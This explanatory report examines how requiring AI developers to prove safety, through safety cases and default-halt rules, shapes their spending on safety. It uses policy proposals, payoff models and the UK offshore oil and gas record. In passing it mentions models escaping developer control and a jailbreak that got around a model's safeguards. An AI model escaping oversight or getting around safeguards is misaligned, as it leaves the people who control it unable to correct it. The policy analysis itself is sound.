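# How requiring developers to prove safety changes their investment in AI safety

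## What it means to put the burden of proof on an AI developer

Burden reversal, in the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), means requiring a developer to show that its model is safe, instead of requiring an authority to show that it is dangerous. The reversal matters most when nobody can show either. Suppose a company tests whether its new model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the testers find little. They know that such tests miss some abilities, and outside experts disagree about how much a determined user could get out of the model. The company may release the model under the ordinary burden, because the authority cannot show that it is dangerous, but not under the reversed burden, because the company cannot show that it is safe.

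Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A law could shift the burden of proof to them through a default-halt rule, under which they may not start or continue developing or deploying a model unless an assessor, such as a government agency, has accepted a safety case for it. Acceptance does not guarantee that the model is safe. People disagree about whether such a rule would lead developers to put more money and staff into safer designs or mostly into better paperwork.

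### The four parts of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The practice developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s weakened confidence in fixed design rules. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) divide a safety case into an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope, and they sketch one for an imaginary language model that anyone with a free account can use.

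The objective in their sketch is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model could not do serious harm even if it tried, because its abilities fall short of a set of red lines. As evidence, the company would attach its test results and the scripts behind them, the findings of the experts who set the red lines, a report by outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how far later improvements could raise its abilities. The scope limits the case to this model, this kind of access, these safeguards, and a margin for about a year of better prompting and supporting software. Once improvements use up the margin, the company has to write a new case.

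Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case like this would be good enough. A clean record could never show that the objective had been met. To be 95 per cent confident, from experience alone, that an event happens less than once in ten million years of operation, the company would need about thirty million years of operation without it. So the company has to infer a claim about very rare events from a limited set of tests, and any step in that inference can be wrong. The experts may draw a red line in the wrong place, or the tests may miss an ability that users later find.

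AI companies already publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies on how they will test models and when they will add protections. A developer can show that it followed its framework, but in a safety case it would also have to explain why following the framework makes the risk acceptable. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly otherwise, which makes a safety case well suited to a reversed burden of proof. A company can also write a safety case for its own board when no law requires one.

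### Burden of proof and standard of proof

The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. It is different from the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence has to be. People tend to confuse the two in political arguments about AI, and simple arithmetic shows why that is a mistake.

Suppose an assessor judges that a model has probability p of meeting its safety objective. If an authority must prove danger to a standard s, the model goes ahead whenever 1 − p is below s. If the developer must prove safety to a standard t, the model stops whenever p is below t. Who bears the burden therefore matters only when 1 − s < p < t. If both standards are 95 per cent, it matters for any p between 5 and 95 per cent. If both are "more likely than not", it matters only when p is exactly 50 per cent. A model that the assessor thinks 70 per cent likely to be safe enough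 goes ahead if the authority bears the burden. If the developer bears it, the model stops under the 95 per cent standard but goes ahead if the developer need only show that safety is more likely than not.

A lawmaker who reverses the burden of proof without setting a standard of proof has therefore specified little. Real assessors can seldom reduce their assessment of a model to one number, though, and where the evidence is thin the burden probably matters more than this arithmetic suggests. The standard is also separate from the safety objective. The objective is an amount of risk, such as one in ten million per year, while the standard is how sure the assessor must be that the risk lies below that amount, such as 95 per cent, so a law can be strict about either and lax about the other.

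### From disclosure to default halt

Laws and proposals for frontier AI can be roughly ranked by what happens to a model when nobody can judge whether it is safe. A disclosure duty requires the developer to publish how it tests and what it finds, but lets the model go ahead whatever the findings. A blocking power lets an authority stop a model if the authority can justify doing so. A default-halt rule stops the model until the developer can justify going ahead.

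American law has so far gone only as far as requiring disclosure, at least as Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes it. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, classes California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as transparency legislation. Anthropic supported all three, reasoning that nobody yet knew what form the risks would take and that stricter rules might have missed the important ones. *Be It Enacted*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, proposes a federal statute that would also go no further than disclosure. It would require developers to disclose how they evaluate and reduce frontier risks, leave development itself unregulated, and bar several kinds of state AI law for three years.

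By June, Amodei had gone further, comparing frontier models to aircraft and writing that government should block or reverse the release of those that fail high standards of safety. Taken alone, that comes close to a default halt. His concrete measures are weaker because they would let government block a model "if it is determined, in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". Someone would have to establish that the risks are unacceptable, and the model would stay on the market if the assessment were inconclusive.

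Anthropic's draft federal bill, which reached members of Congress in October 2026, puts the burden on government more plainly. According to Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt it. The department would need a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of this kind. The summary doesn't give a standard of proof, so it is unclear how sure the judge would have to be.

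In The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*, an Anthropic spokesperson described this as a power for government to "block or deter dangerous deployments". The bill does give government that power, but it belongs on the middle rung of the ladder. The uncertain model from the opening example would still go ahead, and so would a model that officials thought was probably dangerous, if the expected harm were too small or too distant. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the newsletter writer thezvi cites another critic, Nathan Calvin, who complains that the bill seems to create "an enormously high bar" for blocking anything.

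### Amodei's five principles

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) went further than the bill from his company, Anthropic. He still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he sets out five principles for legislation. The fullest summaries are in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Hot Air's hostile commentary, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026). Neither summary specifies who bears the burden of proof under each principle, so the entries in the right-hand column below are inferences from what would trigger a stop.

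| Principle | What the law would do | Who would have to show what |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment before release, and also when a company starts to train a new frontier model or to use it internally; make serious incidents public | Nobody has to prove anything; the developer reports |
| Testing and auditing | Require tests by government or licensed third parties; let government block release, training or internal use through a defined process | Government shows an unacceptable risk |
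| Embedded evaluators | Give independent evaluators access close to an employee's | Nobody; the evaluators gather evidence |
| Speed limit | For perhaps 60 to 90 days, forbid the use of a much more capable model to improve later models; let an agency extend the period | Nobody; the wait ends by itself unless the agency extends it |
| Pacing | Let an agency set capability thresholds with matching safety and security requirements, and block models that pass a threshold without meeting them | The agency shows high capability and missing safeguards, without having to show imminent danger |

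The speed limit is an automatic stop with no safety case in it. A developer gets past it by waiting, however good or bad its evidence, though the wait does give researchers time to study the new model. (Amodei's target here is full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors without human involvement.)

Pacing comes nearest to burden reversal because the agency would no longer have to argue that a particular model is about to hurt anyone. Past the threshold, high capability itself counts as the danger, which the developer's safeguards can offset. Whether this amounts to a default halt depends on whether training needs the agency's prior approval, which the summaries leave open. The agency has to find any missing safeguard if training may continue until it acts, but the developer has to do so if training may begin only after the agency has checked. I think the choice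 matters in practice because a short-staffed agency would let many models go ahead unchecked under the first rule and delay many under the second.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman use wording closer to a reversed burden of proof in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day. They propose that progress past capability thresholds should depend on showing that the safeguards are sufficient. They don't tie the proposal to a law or say who would enforce it.

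No AI statute is known to reach the top of the ladder. The evidence is thin, because it rests largely on Amodei's description of three state laws, and he is an interested party. A stricter law may exist elsewhere. Still, his campaign for his November principles suggests that American developers don't already need an assessor's acceptance before they train or release a model.

The US government has, however, halted frontier models without such a statute. In June 2026 the White House used export controls to shut down two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to thezvi's *AI #173*, officials cited a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards, and said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed it. So the government gave a reason for the shutdown, but the developer had to meet a condition before the model could return. Thezvi thought this condition was impossible to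 meet, because a model that can repair insecure code can also find the flaws in it. This is one commentator's account of a dispute, but it shows why it matters whether a developer can meet the condition it is set.

### The case for the rule, and the charge that it is a ban

The idea is older than these bills; by 2024 academics, governments and some developers had taken an interest in safety cases for AI, and one version was called "affirmative safety". Under this approach, a regulator would set risk thresholds, and the developer would have to provide evidence that its activities stayed below them. The evidence could concern a model's outputs, internal workings or training, as well as the company's security, safety culture and emergency preparedness.

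Supporters argue that requiring developers to prove safety gives them a reason to invest in it. Amodei considered two ways to slow the industry, capping the computing power used for AI research and blocking models whose safety lags behind their capability. According to Prime's *Глава Anthropic предложил пять принципов законодательного регулирования ИИ* (2026), he prefers blocking because it gives developers a direct reason to make models safer, while a cap only slows them down. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives the example of an algorithm that is ten times less efficient but safer. Under a regime that limits risk, companies would have reason to adopt it because it would lower their assessed risk. They could also advance capabilities whenever they had a strong safety case. The proposal acknowledges that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the regime vulnerable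 to a malicious or incompetent government.

In early online debates among people who work on AI risk, some objected that reversing the burden of proof was a ban in disguise. They argued that if developers must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a model is safe, and nobody knows what would count as proof, the rule forbids all development. Some sympathisers suggested the term "burden of evidence" instead. An advocate of the rule accepted much of the objection but replied that companies should invent the missing tests, and that caution should be the default until they did.

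Whether requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban depends on the model. For a weak model, a developer can argue that it lacks the ability to do great harm. That argument is already failing for some models. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had shown "very real risks to cybersecurity". For a model with dangerous abilities, the developer must argue instead that its safeguards hold or that the model will not use those abilities. Buhl and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of such systems reliably, so a strict standard would act as a ban until researchers found a way. By contrast, the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, whatever safety case a developer made.

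A lower standard draws the opposite objection, that developers could meet it while still acting dangerously. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, argue in Common Dreams (2026) that scientists and regulators cannot reliably determine a model's future dangers, and that case-by-case approval could let companies "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval". The supporters' claim therefore holds only if developers can meet the standard by making models safer and cannot meet it much more cheaply another way.

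A developer facing a default halt has four broad ways to respond. It can spend on real safety work, which lowers the risk or finds out what the risk is. It can do presentation work, which makes acceptance more likely without lowering the risk or finding out what it is. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that a determined company would find hard to game, and notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its own safety policy. The developer can also use redefinition, changing the system or its description so that the rule no longer applies. For instance, it might stay under a coverage threshold, the level of computing power, revenue or capability above which a law takes effect. Finally, it can relocate training or deployment to a country without the rule. A company can do all four at once,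 with different teams and budgets.

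## How the burden of proof changes the return on safety work

A developer that needs permission to proceed can compare its options by their cost and by how much they improve its chance of getting permission. Supporters of shifting the burden of proof to developers expect this comparison to favour real safety work. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), for example, recommends affirmative safety as a way to make developers comply with limits on risk. A small payoff model shows when that expectation holds.

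### Four options under four regimes

Suppose permission to proceed is worth V to a developer, its chance of proceeding is a, and its efforts to improve that chance cost c. Its expected payoff is a × V − c. The developer can do nothing extra, do presentation work, do real safety work, or avoid the rule by redefining its system or moving abroad.

All numbers here are invented. Permission is worth 100, presentation work costs 5, and real safety work costs 20. Avoidance nets 55 after lost sales and reorganisation costs. Each cell below gives the chance of proceeding, then the payoff.

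| Regime | Nothing extra | Presentation work | Real safety work | Avoidance | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary burden | 90%: 90 | 92%: 87 | 98%: 78 | 55 | Nothing extra |
| Reversed burden, weak assessor | 10%: 10 | 70%: 65 | 80%: 60 | 55 | Presentation work |
| Reversed burden, discerning assessor | 10%: 10 | 30%: 25 | 80%: 60 | 55 | Real safety work |
| Reversed burden, near-impossible standard | 0%: 0 | 1%: −4 | 5%: −15 | 55 | Avoidance |

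Under the ordinary burden, real safety work raises the developer's chance of proceeding by eight percentage points. That increase is worth 8 to the developer, but the work costs 20, so the developer does nothing extra. Reversing the burden cuts the payoff of doing nothing from 90 to 10, whether the assessor is weak or discerning. The developer now has to do something, but the reversal alone doesn't determine what it will do.

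Write S for real safety work and P for presentation work. Real safety work beats presentation work when

(a_S − a_P) × V > c_S − c_P.

The extra cost on the right is 15, so with V at 100, real safety work is the better investment only if the assessor accepts it more than 15 percentage points more often than presentation work. The discerning assessor's gap of 50 points meets this condition, but the weak assessor's gap of 10 does not. A strict standard can't replace discernment, since the gap is only 4 points under the near-impossible standard, where almost everybody fails.

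Real safety work must also yield more than avoiding the rule. In this example it yields slightly more, 60 compared with 55. If the cost of safety work rose from 20 to 26, the developer would avoid the rule even though the assessor was as discerning as before. How discerning assessors are and how much it costs developers to avoid the rule are empirical questions.

Higher stakes make real safety work more worthwhile because V multiplies the gap. With the weak assessor, real safety work overtakes presentation work once V passes 150. Under the ordinary burden, it becomes the best option once V passes 250, so a company that expects enormous revenue from a model might do the work without a reversal of the burden of proof. This does not apply under a pure disclosure law, because extra safety work can hardly improve the company's chances there.

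A developer already doing real safety work will also polish its safety case whenever doing so raises the chance of acceptance by more than five percentage points. A polished safety case is therefore weak evidence that the underlying work lacks substance.

A rule can also reduce risk without changing what developers spend. The weak assessor turns away 30 per cent of the developers that offer only presentation work, and some of the models it stops may be dangerous. But this benefit comes from stopping models, so supporters who promise that a rule will increase investment in safety must also show a gap between a_S and a_P.

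### Why silence stops paying

An authority that has to prove danger can do little about a developer that says nothing. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) explains why the authority should still be suspicious of that silence. The paper analyses a "persuasion game" in which an interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, knows several facts about quality and can hide any of them but cannot lie about them.

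Suppose developers have safety scores spread evenly from 1 to 10, and an assessor treats silence as an average score of 5.5. Every developer with a 6 or better publishes. The silent ones now average 3, so those with a 4 or a 5 publish too. The remaining scores of 1 to 3 average 2, so those with a 3 also publish. This continues until only the developers with the worst score have any reason to stay silent. The assessor therefore assumes the worst about anything a developer withholds, and developers respond by disclosing everything.

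An assessor could reason this way under either burden, but a developer's silence is enough to halt a model only under the reversed burden. That difference is the theoretical reason the payoff from doing nothing drops from 90 to 10.

Milgrom's result needs three conditions. The assessor can verify what the firm reports, can tell when the firm is holding something back, and can take in all the information at no cost. For an AI model, the second condition looks the most doubtful. An assessor may be able to repeat a test that the developer reports, but it would struggle to find out whether the developer ran forty others and left them out. If the developer might plausibly never have run a test, its silence about the result proves little. A list of compulsory tests would restore the inference for the tests on the list. (Milgrom suggests treating the number of facts the firm holds as unknown, but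 does not work the case out.)

The theory is also about evidence that already exists. It explains why a developer would hand over its results, but not why the developer would pay to produce them.

### Why presentation work can pay better

Milgrom also considers a buyer that can absorb only some of the facts. The seller then shows the most favourable ones. The buyer knows this and assumes that the hidden facts are no better than the worst one shown, so it isn't fooled, but it still loses information.

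An assessor may have time to study only 20 of a developer's 200 test results. Two models whose best 20 results match will then look the same, even if the other 180 are slightly worse for one model and alarming for the other. A developer that spends money fixing the problems behind those 180 results gets no credit. The assessor's limited time narrows the gap between a_S and a_P, and no change in the burden of proof will widen it again.

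People do exploit such openings, at least in the laboratory. The experiment *Persuasion Bias in Science* had one participant play a researcher seeking approval and another the evaluator. The researcher could use private information to choose a flattering sample. Those playing researchers manipulated their samples much as the theory being tested predicted, and they always benefited from being able to do so, but the evaluators departed significantly from the theory. The game differs from review by a government agency with expert staff, but it gives a reason to doubt that assessors will discount selected evidence by exactly the right amount.

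A developer can shortchange safety without hiding anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study what happens when an employer rewards one part of a job and cannot measure another. Their leading example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of the idea feared that teachers would drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and expression. (The paper also mentions a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who gave her class answers to the statewide test in order to improve her own rating.)

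In the teacher example, suppose a unit of measured work is worth B₁ to the employer, a unit of unmeasured work is worth B₂, and each extra unit of measured work displaces d units of unmeasured work. The best reward for measured work is then proportional to

B₁ − d × B₂,

with a further reduction if the measure is noisy and the employee dislikes risk. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 20 and d is one half, the best reward is zero. The employer should pay a flat wage even though it has a good measure of part of the job.

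Under a default-halt rule, the whole value of permission depends on what the assessor can observe. An assessor can easily see that a model has passed a known test for help with biological weapons. A search for unforeseen ways a model might fail is much harder to observe, particularly when it finds nothing. If the same engineers do both jobs, they have reason to spend more of their time on the known tests. Some of this would still be real safety work, since known tests can reveal real dangers, but the developer would be choosing it for how easily the assessor can observe it.

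Holmstrom and Milgrom's usual remedy is to weaken the reward, but an assessor can't easily do that under a default-halt rule, because the rule consists of the threat to halt. Their theory suggests other remedies. A developer could give measurable and unmeasurable work to different people, so that the measurable work doesn't take time from the unmeasurable work. The assessor could observe more of the neglected work, perhaps through the embedded evaluators Amodei proposes. A regulator could also make the competing activity less rewarding. Amodei's speed limit might do a little of this by delaying one of the rewards for building a more capable model.

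The effect of a strong reward for measured work depends largely on the sign of d. Someone writing a careful argument for an assessor may notice a hole in the testing, and filling it may produce better research. In that case d is negative, so measured work leads to more unmeasured work and a strong reward increases both. The theory also allows the opposite case, in which measured work crowds out unmeasured work, as when teachers drill for a test. Advocates of safety cases tend to imagine the first case, while critics imagine the second.

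### Why a very high standard can produce less research

So far the assessor has only accepted or rejected finished work. A developer also decides how much evidence to gather before it applies. Henry and Ottaviani (2019) model this decision in *Research and the Approval Process*, with drug companies and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mind.

Neither side knows at the start whether the product is good. The applicant pays for research bit by bit, and everyone sees the results. It gains the same amount from approval whether the product is good or bad, so it values evidence only as a means of persuasion. The assessor gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Let q be the shared belief that the product is good. An assessor forced to decide at once would approve when

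q × gain ≥ (1 − q) × loss.

If a wrong approval does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the cutoff for approval is a 90 per cent probability, q, that the system is safe. An applicant with one chance to apply stops its research as soon as q reaches 90 per cent, even if another cheap experiment might reveal a problem. It also stops if q falls so low that more research no longer seems worth its cost.

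When the assessor demands more evidence for approval, the applicant gives up sooner after bad news because approval is further away. Suppose q starts at 50 per cent, the assessor approves at 90, and the applicant gives up at 20. Since new evidence leaves q unchanged on average, the applicant's chance of reaching approval is (50 − 20)/(90 − 20), or 43 per cent. If the assessor raises its standard to 95 and the applicant responds by giving up at 30, the chance falls to 20/65, or 31 per cent. Under the higher standard, the assessor learns more about products that do well in early research but less about those that do badly.

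If q starts low enough, the applicant does no research under any standard the assessor announces. This theoretical result is the closest match to the bottom row of the payoff table. It would be a problem for frontier AI, because the models that look most doubtful at the outset would get the least study. But in Henry and Ottaviani's theory, research only reveals whether a product is good. An AI developer can often change its model after a bad result, so it has a reason to continue its research that their applicant lacks.

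In Henry and Ottaviani's model, the applicant also does more research when the assessor fixes its standard in advance. An assessor that decides case by case keeps asking for more research because it doesn't pay for it. The applicant anticipates this and gives up early. Both sides do better if the assessor can commit to a somewhat lower standard. Henry and Ottaviani see the FDA moving in this direction. A 1938 law let it demand more evidence, and under amendments in 1962 it set standards for drug trials. An assessor of AI models would probably start by deciding case by case, because nobody yet knows how to write a good standard for models with dangerous abilities.

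The paper also contains an argument against strong assessors. When research is expensive enough, society can do better by leaving more control with the applicant, because a demanding assessor ignores the cost of the research and the applicant's benefit from approval. This conclusion counts society's welfare as the applicant's payoff plus the assessor's, so it applies to frontier AI only if the assessor's loss from a bad approval includes the harm to everyone else. A large enough potential catastrophe would then push the approval cutoff close to certainty.

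High standards may also make real safety work much more expensive. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, assumes that the costs of AI accidents fall as a power of the amount of safety training data, as measured errors in machine learning often do. If the exponent is one half, halving those costs takes four times as much data, and cutting them to a tenth takes a hundred times as much. The payoff table leaves out this increase because it uses a fixed cost of 20. Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards raise investment, but that strict ones reduce profits and could slow adoption or drive the AI provider out of the market. He restricts the analysis to lower-impact errors, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, so it has little direct bearing on catastrophes.

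### Adding a rival

Real safety work takes time, and a rival may use that time to get ahead. Presentation work and doing nothing cause no delay. Suppose permission is worth 100 to each of two developers if they move at the same speed. If one is slower, permission is worth 70 to it and 130 to the other.

If the burden of proof isn't reversed, the only developer doing real safety work gets 98 per cent of 70, minus the work's cost of 20, which is about 49. Its careless rival gets 90 per cent of 130, or 117. If both were careful, each would get 78. A developer might therefore want to be careful and still decide that it would lose too much by going first.

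A reversed burden that binds both developers, with the discerning assessor, removes this penalty. Each gets 60 from real safety work if the other does it too. One could try to steal a lead with presentation work, but it would get 30 per cent of 130, less 5, which is only 34. (This ignores what a developer gains when the assessor turns its rival down, which might make passing even more attractive.)

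If the rule binds only one developer, the penalty grows. That developer now gets 80 per cent of 70, less 20, which is 36. It trails its unregulated rival by 81, compared with 68 when it was careful voluntarily, because it bears the risk of refusal as well as the delay. Avoiding the rule still nets 55, so the developer leaves, even though under the same assessor both developers did real safety work when the rule bound them both.

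Requiring both developers to prove safety is not enough if the assessor judges safety cases poorly. A developer whose rival is doing real safety work could get 86 from presentation work, or 60 by matching the rival. If the rival is already relying on presentation work, the developer gets only 36 from real safety work and 65 from presentation work. Competition makes the assessor's poor judgement more harmful, because the developer with the thin safety case also gets to market first.

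*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) gives formal support for part of this argument. It models a company that builds a general-purpose AI system and another that adapts it for a particular use. They share the revenue. A simple version of this game, again with invented numbers, shows how a partial rule can reduce safety. In this version, the companies earn 2 for each unit of safety in the finished product and split the money equally, and each company pays the square of the safety it adds.

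Without a rule, the builder and the adapter each add 0.5, so the product reaches a safety level of 1, and each company earns 0.75. Now suppose a regulator makes only the adapter responsible for ensuring that the product reaches at least 0.9. The builder can then stop spending on safety, because the adapter must make up the difference. The product's safety falls from 1 to 0.9. The builder's profit rises to 0.90, while the adapter's falls to 0.09.

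A rule that binds both companies can help everyone. If the builder must reach 0.6 and the adapter must bring the product to 1.2, safety rises to 1.2 and each company earns 0.84. Neither would have spent that much without the rule, because half the benefit would have gone to the other. Laufer and colleagues call such a rule a commitment device, because each company can count on the other to do its share.

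The analogy with rival developers is imperfect, because a builder and an adapter share the gains from a safer product, while rivals take customers from each other. The backfiring result also depends on the model's setup. Tsoy doesn't find it in his version, which has several competing adapters, and he attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. In his model, competition can even lead the adapters to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, because they pay for their own accidents. Neither paper models two frontier developers racing each other, so the argument about rivals rests mainly on the assumption that caution takes time and that time is valuable.

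### What the payoff model leaves out

The payoff table leaves out what a developer may have to pay if its model causes harm after release. Suppose that harm would cost the developer 200, and that a released model has a 10 per cent chance of causing it without real safety work and a 1 per cent chance with it. Under the ordinary burden, doing nothing now pays 72, presentation work 69 and real safety work 76, so liability makes real safety work the best option even without reversing the burden. Real safety work also becomes the best option when the assessor is weak, because presentation work falls to 51 while real safety work pays 58, just above the 55 from avoidance.

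Liability works only if the developer can pay. A company can't lose more than it owns, so liability loses force for the disasters that most worry supporters of burden reversal. Liability can also discourage research, since a developer that expects to keep less of its gains has less reason to investigate a doubtful product. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) therefore favours lenient approval without liability when a good product would bring large benefits to people other than its maker, and recommends using liability to discourage excessive experimentation when those benefits are small. The paper notes that aircraft regulation relies more on liability than drug regulation does, and that the Boeing 737 MAX was tested for less than two years, while new drugs take twelve years on average to reach approval. In the paper's model, a product is good or bad from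 the start, so the model doesn't capture a developer making its product safer.

Reputation also gives developers a reason to spend on safety before any assessor asks. In Tsoy's model, the businesses that use an AI system suffer when it misbehaves, so they will pay its provider more for a safer one. "Nothing extra" in the payoff table should therefore mean no safety spending beyond what customers already pay for. Tsoy expects that amount may be too low, because the provider doesn't capture the full benefit of its safety spending.

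Many people at AI companies also care about safety for its own sake. If a developer valued real safety work at more than 12 in its own right, it would choose that work even under the ordinary burden. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for employees like this, who will do some good work for a flat wage. In one of their examples, a builder on a fixed fee divides his time between quality, which nobody can measure, and finishing on time. Any bonus for finishing on time makes him abandon quality. By analogy, a reversed burden could move committed researchers from useful work they were already doing to the safety case, and a count of safety staff would not show the loss.

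The payoff table also assumes that a developer knows its chances, which requires knowing roughly how risky its model is. Often it won't know this, and real safety work may then reveal a serious problem that it can't fix. Suppose this happens 30 per cent of the time, and that the authority learns of the problem and stops the model. Under the ordinary burden, the payoff from real safety work drops from 78 to about 49, while the payoff from doing nothing stays at 90, so the developer has a good reason not to look for problems. Under the reversed burden, the payoff from not looking is only 10, so the developer has much less to lose by finding out. It may still misjudge how much safety work it needs. A developer that wrongly believes its model is safe will tend to overrate its chances with a thin safety case, and may learn otherwise only when the assessor turns it down.

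## Whether safety cases changed spending and accidents in UK offshore oil and gas

Since 30 November 1995, it has been an offence to run an oil or gas installation in British waters without an accepted safety case. The offshore industry has therefore long operated under a default-halt rule, and there are records of what its companies spent and how often oil or gas leaked from their equipment.

### From detailed rules to safety cases

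Britain first regulated offshore safety through detailed rules, which grew out of 1930s licence conditions for onshore drilling. In 1965 the Sea Gem, the country's first offshore drilling rig, collapsed and killed 13 workers. A 1971 law put a manager in charge of safety on each installation and gave inspectors the power to check compliance. Under a 1974 law, employers in general were expected to assess the risks of their own workplaces, but the detailed offshore rules stayed. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made*, argue that these rules encouraged a "compliance mentality". An oil company that satisfied every rule had little reason to look for dangers the rules left out.

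On 6 July 1988, flammable condensate leaked from a pump on the Piper Alpha platform after workers restarted it following maintenance. The explosions and fire killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, made 106 recommendations in November 1990. The first was to require operators to submit a safety case for each installation. He also wanted the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, to take over offshore safety from the Department of Energy.

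The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992 put the first recommendation into law. They required duty holders (the operators of fixed platforms and the owners of mobile rigs) to show that their management systems would keep them within the law, and that they had made the risk of major accidents as low as reasonably practicable, a test that takes account of cost. Existing installations could keep working until the end of November 1995 without HSE having accepted their safety case, provided that HSE had received it by November 1993.

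The regulations reversed the burden of proof but set a fairly low standard. In *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, the regulator, HSE, tells its inspectors that accepting a safety case "does not mean that the installation is safe". It says that to "demonstrate" something means to show it rather than prove it, and that inspectors should use professional judgement rather than extensive scrutiny. Inspectors accept a case based on the information in it, without first verifying that information. They can still reject a case if the hazard analysis is too weak to support decisions about risk, or if further precautions are reasonably practicable.

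HSE did not refuse any of the first safety cases. In *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*, Baily (1996), an HSE inspector, counted 225 acceptances for existing installations by the deadline. He wrote that many of these operators won acceptance by committing to major improvement programmes, because there had not been time to finish the work. Letting installations operate on such a commitment is milder than the default halt in the payoff model.

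A revision in 2005 reduced the paperwork. Before that, operators had to resubmit their safety cases every three years. Under the new rules, they kept one case for the life of the installation, reviewed it thoroughly every five years, and asked HSE to accept any material change. HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) estimates that a typical production platform would make 6 submissions over 25 years instead of 16. HSE could then spend less time assessing cases and more time inspecting installations. New regulations replaced the 2005 rules in nearly all British waters in 2015 but kept the same framework.

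### What operators built and what they wrote

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) studied the effects of the regulations before the transition period had ended. Researchers from the University of Aberdeen interviewed 78 managers from 21 duty holders and four contractors, obtained full cost figures from 19 of the duty holders, and collected questionnaires from 1,102 offshore workers. HSE staff examined their own assessment records and the risk calculations in 13 safety cases.

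The cost figures are the most useful part because they separate spending on changes to plant from spending on preparing documents. The table shows what the 19 duty holders spent, in millions of pounds, in response to Cullen's recommendations and the regulations. Some of the 1995 spending was projected.

| Type of spending | 1992 | 1993 | 1994 | 1995 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
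| Changes to plant | 22.2 | 199.7 | 283.0 | 274.7 | 779.6 | 80% |
| Preparing safety cases | 31.6 | 47.1 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 134.5 | 14% |
| Management systems, training and other internal costs | 9.9 | 20.6 | 15.9 | 10.2 | 56.7 | 6% |

Companies spent almost six times as much on physical changes to their installations as on preparing their safety cases. The largest named item was £202 million for temporary refuges, where workers can shelter during a fire. Companies also spent £121 million on moving or separating living quarters, £78 million on shutdown and isolation valves, and £70 million on gas detection.

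In 1992 these companies spent more on preparing cases than on the plant changes in the table, but by 1995 they were spending 11 times as much on plant. They also spent £112.5 million on other plant changes in 1992, which the researchers counted as predating the regulations. Someone who judged a similar rule for AI by its first year might see mostly documents and conclude too early that it had failed.

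The survey probably understates the cost of the paperwork, because only six oil companies included senior managers' time. The researchers thought the omitted time might add about £100 million. Even if the 19 companies accounted for that whole amount, changes to plant would still make up 73 per cent of their spending.

The split between hardware and paperwork is only a rough guide to how much spending went on real safety work and how much on presentation. Some of the money spent preparing safety cases paid for quantitative risk assessment, which estimates the likelihood and consequences of accidents. Managers said it had revealed risks they hadn't known about and helped them decide where to spend, so it was partly real safety work, though some of them doubted its overall death estimates. Many managers also complained about paperwork, but most thought better procedures, awareness and management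 had done more for safety than the new equipment.

By March 1995, HSE had sent duty holders 13 notes about problems they had to solve before it would accept their safety cases, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. In a limited sample of cases, only about 10 per cent of the notes led to tangible safety improvements, while 45 per cent led to a clearer explanation and 45 per cent to more information.

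Some of the improvements were substantial. One operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another agreed to add heat protection along the routes to its lifeboats. HSE objected that the owner of one drilling rig had not shown the risks to be tolerable and would not commit to upgrading the rig. The owner withdrew its safety case and then stopped offering the rig in Britain, so a count of refused cases would not include it.

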